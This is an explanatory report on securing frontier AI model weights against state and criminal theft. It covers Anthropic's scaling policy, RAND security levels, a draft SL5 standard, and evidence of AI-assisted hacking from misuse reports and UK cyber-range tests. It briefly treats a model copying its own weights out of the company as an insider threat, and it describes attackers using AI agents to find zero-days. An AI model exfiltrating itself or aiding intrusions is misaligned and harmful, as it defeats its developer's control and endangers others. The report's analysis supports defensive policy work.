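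Anthropic rated the overall catastrophic risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model and with significant uncertainty. It kept its existing ASL-3 security controls. This did not break the policy then in force, which no longer contained the conditional sentence. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would probably have struggled to rule out CBRN-4, because one of that threshold's examples of substantial help to a state programme was "substantially accelerating existing processes". That version required Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show otherwise, and Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 security. If the 2025 rules had still applied in June 2026, targeted state attackers might well have come into scope.

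None of this proves that a state with stolen weights would be much more dangerous. A state that already has a good weapons programme might save some months of work but gain no ability it could not eventually have developed itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agreed with Anthropic that the next model probably did not cross CB-2.

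But the reviewers also thought the evidence was thin. Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts in the human-run tests, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, the model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price, and a state that had stolen the weights could spend more. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in the same test had two to ten times the model's resources, and worried that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability.

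The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings before release, although it had given outside testers an early version of the model to study other risks. Anthropic had promised to discuss the remaining risk from Mythos 5 in its next Risk Report. thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for an outside review of that report but had not.

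Thieves may also be able to take models that a company has not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had trained a stronger model that it did not plan to release, and quoted the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions for internal use. The judgement that states gain little from theft therefore has to be true of the most capable weights a company stores, including any it has not released.

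### No company can stop a top state

The feasibility argument is that a company has fewer resources than the strongest state operations, which RAND calls OC5. Even a large technology company cannot vet every supplier, contractor and data-centre technician as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can search them for weak points. A company that promised to stop such an operation probably couldn't keep its promise, and governments and customers might rely on it.

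An honest exclusion is useful because it tells everyone else which attackers the company can't handle. Even for weaker threats, Anthropic was cautious in version 3.0. It expected to keep its models from helping individuals and small teams cause catastrophes, but said it could not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. On this view, a developer should protect against the attackers it can realistically stop and say clearly where that protection ends.

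### A careful company falls behind careless ones

Anthropic's main argument since February 2026 has been about competition. If strong security, or a pause until it is ready, delays a developer by a year, customers move to rivals that kept going, and the least careful company ends up with the most advanced model. The careful company also loses the money and the access to frontier models that it needs for safety research. For this reason, Anthropic separates its own plans from its industry-wide recommendations in version 3.0.

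The argument is stronger for weight theft than for many other risks, because a state that wants a powerful model can take it from whichever company protects it least. Suppose five developers hold equally capable models, and a state has an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each one in a given year. The chance that it gets at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If one developer cuts its risk to 1 per cent, the overall chance falls only to about 35 per cent. If all five do, it falls to about 5 per cent. One company's effort might help even less, because the state could reassign the people targeting that company to the others.

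This is a good reason for industry-wide rules but a limited defence of one company's exclusion. Every developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them will pay for protection against states. It also leaves open how large the risk is. Anthropic accepted this in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, where it promised to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total. If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' protections. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

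According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it would delete the weights of a model that needed ASL-3 if it couldn't secure them, even with temporary measures. Applied to states, that rule would have barred Anthropic from keeping a model that needed protection against them until it could provide that protection. The competition argument is therefore mainly a case against pausing or deleting, and it doesn't explain why a company that carries on can't spend more on security.

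Competition doesn't always discourage spending on weight security. Stolen weights may help a foreign rival build a cheaper version of a company's product, so the company has a commercial reason to prevent theft. But it has no commercial reason to spend in proportion to the harm that theft would cause everyone else.

When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it also said that careful developers might pause while others carried on, a danger that had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. This competition argument led Anthropic to avoid a binding promise to pause. According to its page of policy updates, version 3.1 later added that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

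The conditional promises in version 3.0 are meant to soften the problem. Besides the possible delays, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if there is strong evidence that it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, though it won't necessarily delay development to do so. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information about competitors that these promises depend on. This information is especially hard to get for security, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret. Each may therefore hold back partly because it can't see how much the others are doing. Outside auditors could help by confirming a company's protections without publishing them.

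### Stopping states is a government's job

People don't usually expect a private company to defend itself against a foreign army. Governments can expel spies, impose sanctions, threaten retaliation and use classified warnings that companies never see. A developer can secure its buildings and monitor its network, but it cannot punish the country behind an attack. This is a natural defence of excluding state-level attackers, though it isn't Anthropic's official reason for its own exclusion. Other dangerous industries have divided responsibility between companies and governments in a similar way.

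#### Nuclear plants

Under US rules, applicants for a nuclear power plant licence need not provide measures specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (10 CFR 50.13). The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, adopted the rule in 1967, after an opponent of two planned reactors at Turkey Point in Florida argued that the commission should consider an attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the commission's position in 1968.

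Section 73.1 sets a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, so operators cannot choose for themselves which attackers to prepare for. The description includes well-trained, armed people who are willing to die, may have help from an insider, and may use vehicle bombs or cyberattacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), today's regulator, keeps some details of the threat secret and stages mock assaults on plants at least once every three years.

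So the US nuclear operator handles a threat that the state has defined, and the state takes responsibility for stronger enemies. When the NRC revised the design-basis threat in 2007, it declined to require operators to defend against aircraft attacks, which it considered the responsibility of the armed forces and other federal agencies. But the Price-Anderson Act, which sets up the compensation scheme for nuclear accidents, excludes claims arising from an act of war, so the scheme does not promise to pay victims if the government fails to defend the country.

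A regulator can also draw the line in the wrong place. In 2006, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised how the NRC had drawn up an earlier version of the threat. The NRC had removed some weapons from the list after hearing from the industry, which the auditors said made it look as if the agency had considered what companies could reasonably defend against as well as what terrorists might do. AI developers face the same temptation when they choose their own threat model, because the attackers they leave out are also the most expensive to stop.

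Deterrence is possible against a military attack on a power plant because the attack is visible and the country behind it can expect retaliation, but a theft of weights may go unnoticed for months, and the thief can deny it. A reactor also releases its radiation near the plant, while a stolen model can do harm anywhere. Section 73.1's separate threat definition for theft of bomb-grade nuclear material may be a closer comparison, since that danger also comes from what the thief does later.

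#### Cyber insurance

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, told its insurers that standalone cyber policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023 had to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. Lloyd's had a different reason for its exclusion. It was worried that one attack could spread to thousands of policyholders at once and cause losses larger than the market could absorb.

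Lloyd's cyber exclusion is narrower than people often assume. Besides war losses, Lloyd's required insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. An insurer could still cover a company whose files a foreign intelligence service had stolen. Lloyd's also required policies to set out how the insurer and the policyholder would decide whether a state was behind an attack.

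By default, the policyholder bears the excluded loss. In 2022 the US Treasury asked the public whether the federal government should create some form of insurance for catastrophic cyber incidents, but Lloyd's required the exclusion without waiting for a public scheme, when no one else had agreed to pay. Still, a policyholder knows about the exclusion before signing and can look for other cover, spend more on defence or keep money in reserve.

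People who might be harmed by a stolen AI model have no contract with the developer. They didn't agree to carry the excluded risk, and most will never have heard of it. Publishing the exclusion therefore doesn't make it fair to them, even if a similar exclusion would be fair between an insurer and an informed customer.

#### Who has taken on the risk for AI weights

| | What the exclusion covers | Who drew the line | Who carries the excluded risk |
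|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Attacks by enemies of the United States | The regulator | The federal government defends against them; the nuclear accident scheme does not pay claims arising from war |
| Lloyd's cyber policies | War, and state-backed attacks that seriously damage a state | Lloyd's, in contracts that customers accept | The policyholder, unless someone else covers it |
| Anthropic's ASL-3, 2024 and 2025 versions | Targeted state programmes and about ten state-level groups | Anthropic | Nobody by agreement; in practice, whoever the stolen model harms |

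No government appears to have publicly accepted responsibility for protecting a private developer's weights from other states, the way the US government has for nuclear plants. Governments have offered advice and warnings that can inform a company's defence, but the company still has to provide that defence itself. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed guidance from US and allied agencies on deploying AI systems securely among the documents it would follow where appropriate, and three US agencies issued the September 2026 warning about distillation.

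The checks on the threats that the developer does claim to cover are also weaker than the nuclear ones. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to plan audits of its security and testing by independent experts, and to share the findings with its own management. No outside body had the NRC's role of defining the threat and testing the defenses with its own mock attackers. In version 3.0, Anthropic said that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments were good enough. That would be closer to the nuclear arrangement, but the power to reject a company's argument would not enable auditors to stop a foreign intelligence service.

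Lawmakers have started to deal with theft mainly through reporting. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In a policy proposal from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested a broader definition that covers any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights. Under that definition, a theft by an excluded state would count as an incident before anyone was hurt. A prompt report could help a government trace the thief, warn other companies or prepare for an attack, but it could not get the weights back.

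## How far are developers from stopping a state, and what would it take?

The leading US developers probably could not stop a determined state from stealing their weights today, and Anthropic has more or less admitted it. Closing the gap would take years of construction, new hardware and probably help from governments. People who agree on that still disagree about how much protection a company needs once its models can do AI research themselves.

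### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, but the report is unverified. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on security reviews and two unnamed people. It isn't clear who did the reviews, or whether the reviewers checked the companies against a list of measures or tried to break in. Newmoney, in a Greek account of the report, points out that the ratings estimate how well the companies would resist an attack and don't mean that anyone has stolen a model.

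Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices. Rosen said OpenAI and Anthropic "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

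If Rosen is right, the companies may also be vulnerable to attackers they claim to stop. Anthropic could fall short of SL3 and still meet its own ASL-3 standard, which excludes some insiders that SL3 covers. But if the shortfall gave an organised crime group a way in, Anthropic's claim would be false even within its stated limits.

Neither company appears to have disputed the rating. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, another Greek account, Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more to counter advanced state threats, and called protecting the strongest models a national security matter that companies and governments must handle together. OpenAI replied that model security is one of its main priorities and that it has many layers of protection, some of which use AI.

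Anthropic had already acknowledged in August, in its *Risk Report* (2026) as Gupta summarises it, that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It also said that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. The claim about its rivals is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't see their defences in detail and looks better if nobody else has done more.

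#### What they already do

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model that copied its own weights out of the company would be an attacker with inside access, and the August report lists weight security, closed test environments and reviews of code changes among the measures that should stop Anthropic's own models from doing harm.

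OpenAI has taken similar steps. According to Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a 2025 Financial Times report, the company keeps much of its technology on computers with no internet connection and controls entry to some rooms with fingerprint scans. To protect the weights, it blocks any internet connection it has not specifically approved.

Written promises have sometimes lagged behind such practices. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wrote that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo also wrote that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measure, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their policies since then.

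States also gained a new reason to want the weights. Two days before the Financial Times report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A model that can help break encryption would clearly be valuable to a foreign intelligence agency, which makes it harder to argue that a state would gain little from theft.

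### What state hackers have already managed

State hackers have beaten technology companies with large, experienced security teams. In 2023, hackers whom US officials linked to China got into Microsoft's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, reported in 2024 that the hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired. With it they could forge the tokens that show a user has already logged in, and a separate flaw let them use this key, meant for consumer accounts, to get into organisations' accounts too.

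The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft, which had missed it. When the board reported, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. The board blamed the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors.

In 2020, hackers slipped malicious code into a supplier's software updates, for network management software made by the US company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke further into the networks that interested them. Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said in February 2021 that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In April, the US government formally attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

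One victim was FireEye, a security company that other firms hired to investigate break-ins. The hackers stole the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences. FireEye discovered the operation about nine months after the first malicious updates went out.

These cases show that such operations can work and can go unnoticed for a long time, but they don't reveal the success rate, because failed attempts and undetected thefts rarely become public. They are also an imperfect comparison for weight theft, because a signing key is tiny and removing several terabytes unnoticed would have been much harder.

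No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND had counted two leaks by 2024, of a Meta model and a Mistral model, and both apparently came from outsiders who had been given copies by the developers. But the lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. For example, the New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and read employees' discussions of its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

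### What SL4 and SL5 would add

A company at SL4 has to withstand a state's standard operations, so it can no longer assume that its suppliers, network equipment and staff are all trustworthy. Gupta reports that Rosen said stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of the supply chain and limiting employees' access. At SL5, the same kinds of measures must withstand a state's top-priority operations.

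*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what stopping a state would involve. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, adapted from a catalogue that US government agencies already use. It concentrates on measures that a company has to start years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips, and leaves many others to later versions. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, although the Task Force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

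#### A network with no way out

The SL5 network is not connected to any outside network. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that work directly with the most sensitive models. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents run less thoroughly checked experiments elsewhere on the network, in confined environments.

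Each enclave must fit inside one building and has a physical limit on how much data can leave it, meant to stop theft even if every other defence fails. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the outgoing link carries at most 100 kilobytes per second. An intruder using the whole link would need about 230 days to send the file out. The same link could carry roughly 25,000 tokens of model output per second, enough for about 500 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second. These numbers are invented, but they show why a limit that barely affects an internal research team could be unworkable for a product with millions of users.

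The design is for training, research and use within the company. Its network has no internet connection, so a developer couldn't use it to sell online access to a model. Any model offered to the public would need a different arrangement or weaker protection. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less over time, because they think more of frontier models' value will come from doing research inside the company than from serving customers.

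The limit also makes it harder to train one model across several sites. Any transfer above the limit would have to use encrypted physical media, such as drives carried from one building to another. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make distributed training infeasible, and ask whether network links between sites could ever be secure enough against a state.

#### Buildings, chips and staff

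The buildings would follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold classified material. These rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and generally no windows. Shielding stops spies from reconstructing data from the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. Racks that process the most sensitive models need additional shielding that cuts the power of these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

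Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before using them. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep the decrypted weights out of reach of the rest of the computer, even if an attacker controls that computer. They say Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, because some of their protections depend on the computer's main processor. Commercial chip makers also don't design for physical attacks on the hardware. Manufacturers have to include the missing features before they finalise a chip's design, so a developer can't add them to chips it already owns.

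The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Candidates fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company rechecks them at least every 18 months. But a private company can search only records it can lawfully access, and Thiergart and colleagues say developers may need government help to vet people well enough.

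The company also has to check what it brings in from outside. It needs to inspect equipment for tampering and counterfeit parts, and screen data for instructions or corrupted examples that an attacker could hide there for a model to read or learn from. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available screening methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so a company could meet every requirement in the draft and still have this known gap.

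### What it would cost

Nevo says that no existing facility or security plan can make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The largest published cost estimate is for full-scale data centres that could do both, at tens of billions of dollars. RAND's budget ceiling for an OC5 attack is $1 billion, so one secure site could cost many times as much as the operation it has to stop. Nevo's estimate includes computing capacity that developers need anyway, and doesn't separate it from the cost of security.

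Time may be a tighter constraint than money. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues argue that this requires starting now, because companies can't quickly add buildings, specialised chips or a vetting system. They call this optionality, meaning that a company prepares to adopt the strictest protections without committing to use them.

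The security measures would also slow research. Engineers will try fewer ideas if every piece of code must be tested and signed before it touches the weights, and limiting access leaves fewer people to work on each problem. Rosen and the other experts in the Financial Times report expected some loss of speed, but no developer appears to have published a figure for it. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company that rejects isolation is avoiding a severe slowdown or a minor one.

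#### A national sprint

Nevo proposes that the US government also help build the option. The White House would coordinate a programme of a few years across the Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, the NSA and other agencies. The Defense Department's research agency would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Other agencies would share tamper-resistant hardware technology with industry and help companies screen staff, possibly with changes to employment law.

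The government would test secure data centres on a small scale before building large ones. The pilot sites could run models but not train them from scratch. Companies could also use them in an emergency to store a model that proved after training to be more dangerous than expected. The government would own the later, full-scale sites, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as they do the Energy Department's national laboratories.

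Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into strategically important AI systems. They would use zero-day flaws, physical intrusion and insider credentials, which commercial testers cannot fully match. These exercises would be the nearest equivalent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mock assaults on power plants. They would also provide the evidence now missing from claims of protection against states, since a developer cannot hire a foreign intelligence service to test its defences.

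### Anthropic's plans

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it wants to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights. This is almost the wording of its 2024 standard, and "most attackers" can still leave out the states that standard excluded. Anthropic treats the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than firm commitments, and says it will openly grade its own progress toward them.

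In April 2026, Anthropic began two experimental security projects. For one, it built a mock research environment with extreme security to see what its main work would look like under those conditions. It aimed to finish the first phase of the projects by 15 May, but moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on broader security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were "a feasible path forward inside the next 1-2 years", when powerful AI might arrive.

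By 19 October, Anthropic believed it had broadly achieved the substance of the first phase. It had studied which systems would take longest to adapt to working without outside connections, and run workloads in the prototype to measure lost productivity. It had not focused on matching physical security. Anthropic plans to run some models in isolated environments soon and has started adding individual controls to its production systems. It has not said that it will move all its research onto an isolated network.

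The other project, inference verification, checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This could help prevent theft as well as tampering. An intruder who controls a server might try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and checking whether the model would have produced those answers leaves less room to do so. Anthropic has tested a prototype on its live systems and now signs all of its internal token traffic. The signing has caught one rare, harmless fault, which shows that it can find errors but not that it would catch a skilled attacker who knew about it.

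Anthropic also has a list of company-wide improvements and aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027. In October, it added the physical security of data centres to the list because it is building more of its own. The public version of the roadmap leaves out some details that might help attackers, so outsiders won't be able to check fully which improvements the company made.

The dates don't fit together well:

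| Date | Expected development | Whose date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development work, which AI systems check for threats | Anthropic |
| Early 2027 | Earliest plausible time for Anthropic's AI to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Anthropic |
| 1 July 2027 | Most of the planned company-wide security improvements | Anthropic |
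| 2028 | Automated AI researchers at OpenAI | OpenAI, as Thiergart and colleagues cite it |
| 2028 or 2029 | Option for developers to reach SL5 | SL5 Task Force |

Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by the time its AI can automate research. But if that happens in early 2027, the largest security goal will still be months from completion, and the option of SL5 will be at least a year away. These dates are forecasts, and Anthropic calls early 2027 only plausible. If automated research came later, the schedule would be much easier to meet.

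### Is SL4 enough?

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can automate research. It would consider a model to have met this threshold if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It would also consider the threshold met if the rate of AI progress doubled, the doubling plausibly came from automation, and it looked likely to lead to further acceleration.

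Thiergart and colleagues think a company in that position needs more, and they describe a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. A stolen model that could improve itself or design its successors might let a state catch up with or overtake the company it stole from. Governments would therefore have strong reasons to steal such a model or to stop rivals from getting one. A state with these motives would make the theft one of its top priorities, and SL4 isn't meant to stop that kind of operation.

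There is a reasonable case for making SL4 the next goal. Even the top states can run only a handful of top-priority operations, so stealing from a developer at SL4 would use up one of them, and the state might choose to steal something else. SL4 may also be achievable sooner than SL5. If companies had to wait for SL5, the more careful ones might stop while others continued at SL3. A thief would also need a great deal of computing power to run a stolen model as thousands of automated researchers, although the states most able to steal the model are also the most likely to have that computing power.

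These arguments support SL4 as a step, but they don't show that it would be enough. That depends on whether a state would treat the weights as a top priority. Anthropic's description of the threshold suggests that some states would, because it refers to research that could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. The safety argument Anthropic recommends at this threshold has to cover users backed by top-tier states. SL4 could support that argument only if the leading states held back their strongest operations, or if a stolen model were much less useful to them than Thiergart and colleagues expect.

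Anthropic ties the security level to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so the level can change. If the most capable states joined a verifiable regime and followed its rules, a developer might only have to stop the weaker states and criminal groups outside it, and SL4 might be enough. No such regime appears to bind the leading cyber powers yet, so the strongest plausible attacker is still a top state running a top-priority operation, and Anthropic's rule points to SL5.

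## Does the line between state and non-state attackers hold?

A developer can separate states from other attackers by identity (whether a government runs the operation), by technique (whether the attack is new and aimed at one company, or a known method tried on thousands), or by resources (how many people, how much money and what starting position the attackers have). All three tests would exclude a year-long spy operation against one AI company from a security claim and include a lone amateur with a list of leaked passwords. They give different results for many attackers in between, and AI is probably adding to that group.

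Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 lists mixed all three tests, while RAND's classes depend mainly on resources.

### Attackers who fall on both sides

Contractors are hard to classify as state or non-state attackers based on who they are. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese hacking company, along with two Chinese police officers. According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes broke into email accounts at a ministry's request, and sometimes did so on its own initiative and then looked for a ministry to buy the results. In the second case, no government was running the operation, but a government was the likely customer. i-Soon charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 per inbox, well below the $1 million ceiling of RAND's OC3 class.

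Some criminal groups have a state's protection. The UK's National Crime Agency said in 2024 that, before 2019, Russian intelligence services had asked Evil Corp, a Russian crime group, to carry out attacks and espionage against NATO countries. It also said that a former senior official of the FSB, Russia's security service, had used his influence to protect the group. In 2025, Anthropic excluded some groups with "state-level resourcing or backing", but didn't say whether protection from arrest counts as backing.

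A government with few hackers can buy hacking tools. Companies such as Israel's NSO Group sell police forces and intelligence agencies spyware that secretly takes over phones. In 2024, Google's threat analysts attributed 35 of the 72 zero-days known to have been used against Google's products since mid-2014 to commercial spyware vendors. An agency that bought such a tool to spy on an AI company's engineers would be a state using a new technique against a chosen target, perhaps on an OC3 budget.

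The table shows how a claim that excludes states would treat these attackers under each test.

| Attacker | By identity | By technique | By resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor that steals first and looks for a state buyer afterwards | Unclear: a private company with a government customer | Excluded if it uses a new method against one company | Covered if the job costs less than $1 million |
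| Crime group with a state's protection, attacking thousands of firms at once | Covered | Covered | Excluded if protection counts as backing |
| Small government using bought spyware against one company | Excluded | Excluded | Covered if the operation stays small |

A security claim that excludes state attackers is also hard to check after a theft. A theft by a crime group would show that the claim was false, but a theft by a state might not, so outsiders need to know who the thief was. Investigators have often relied on how sophisticated an attack looks, but Anthropic now says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

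### What Anthropic saw its own users do

That judgement comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that used to separate well-resourced state operations from individuals. It now thinks the main difference between states and smaller criminal groups is what they want.

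In one case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist used stolen keys to other people's AI accounts to run the campaign for a month, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. With Claude's help, they found and used a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software. They also built a search engine containing tens of millions of leaked and stolen records, for looking up people linked to the targeted political movement by name.

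Another case involved a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them computing undergraduates, who targeted about fifty organisations. They set up AI agents to search security products for unknown flaws, even while the operators were away. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic called the operation espionage, and some of the material the group gathered matched state intelligence priorities, but Anthropic did not say that a government had ordered the work. The operators could be students, contractors or future state employees.

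CyberScoop's headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, is stronger than the cases support. Anthropic measures uplift by how fast an operation moves, how many victims it reaches and how far it gets into each. It did not combine these measures into a single number or compare the attackers with similar ones working without AI. Its statement that such campaigns would recently have needed many skilled operators is an informed judgement. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, so they don't show what an ordinary criminal can do.

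The victims matter too, because most of the attackers relied on stolen passwords, outdated software and other familiar weaknesses. A company that requires two people to approve access to its weights is a much harder target. In the report's one attempt to reach something similar, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of getting access to an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, although the criminal did steal access keys from an AI vendor. Nobody in the report is known to have tried to copy a model's weights.

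States gain from AI as well. Anthropic linked another operation to Russian state espionage, and found that its operators had automated much of the work, including rebuilding their malicious software whenever a security product detected it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that China was best positioned to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure. So the leading states may stay as far ahead of criminals as they were. But a developer's claim to stop criminals depends on how strong the criminals are compared with its defences, not on how far they trail the states.

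### What the UK tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has better-controlled evidence. It builds simulated company networks and asks a model to take them over. It also times human experts on shorter hacking tasks, or estimates how long they would need, and uses these times to calculate the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time.

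In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The newest models are at the limit of what the test can measure, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more.

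The results on simulated networks changed even faster:

- In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, which AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.
- A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10.
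- In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much better defended network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

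None of these networks had people defending them. The April network also had no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI. A frontier developer relies heavily on noticing an intruder and reacting, so the tests leave out one of its main defences. The NCSC warned that the December result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But the agency also said that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

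Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what an attacker could do after getting inside than of getting in. The models were trying to obtain a single small secret, not terabytes of weights.

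AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, whereas criminals using the public versions would face refusals and monitoring. But some criminals use stolen accounts, and others can use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking, and later found that the gap had narrowed. It cautioned that this didn't show whether open models would match the most recent jumps. If they do, criminals would have something like Zero Energy's attacker, without safeguards, some months later.

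### How much work would AI have to do?

RAND's figures allow a rough estimate of how much AI would have to help a crime syndicate before it could match a state. An OC3 operation has ten people for several months, which is 40 person-months if "several" means four. An OC4 operation has 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. Each member of the syndicate would therefore have to do the work of 30 people, or 40 if the syndicate had three months and 20 if it had six.

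The figure of 1,200 person-months is probably too high. An OC4 budget of $10 million is only about $8,300 per person-month, which is little for a full-time specialist, so some of the 100 people may work part-time or draw their salaries from elsewhere. If they spent half their time on the operation, the syndicate would need a multiple of 15.

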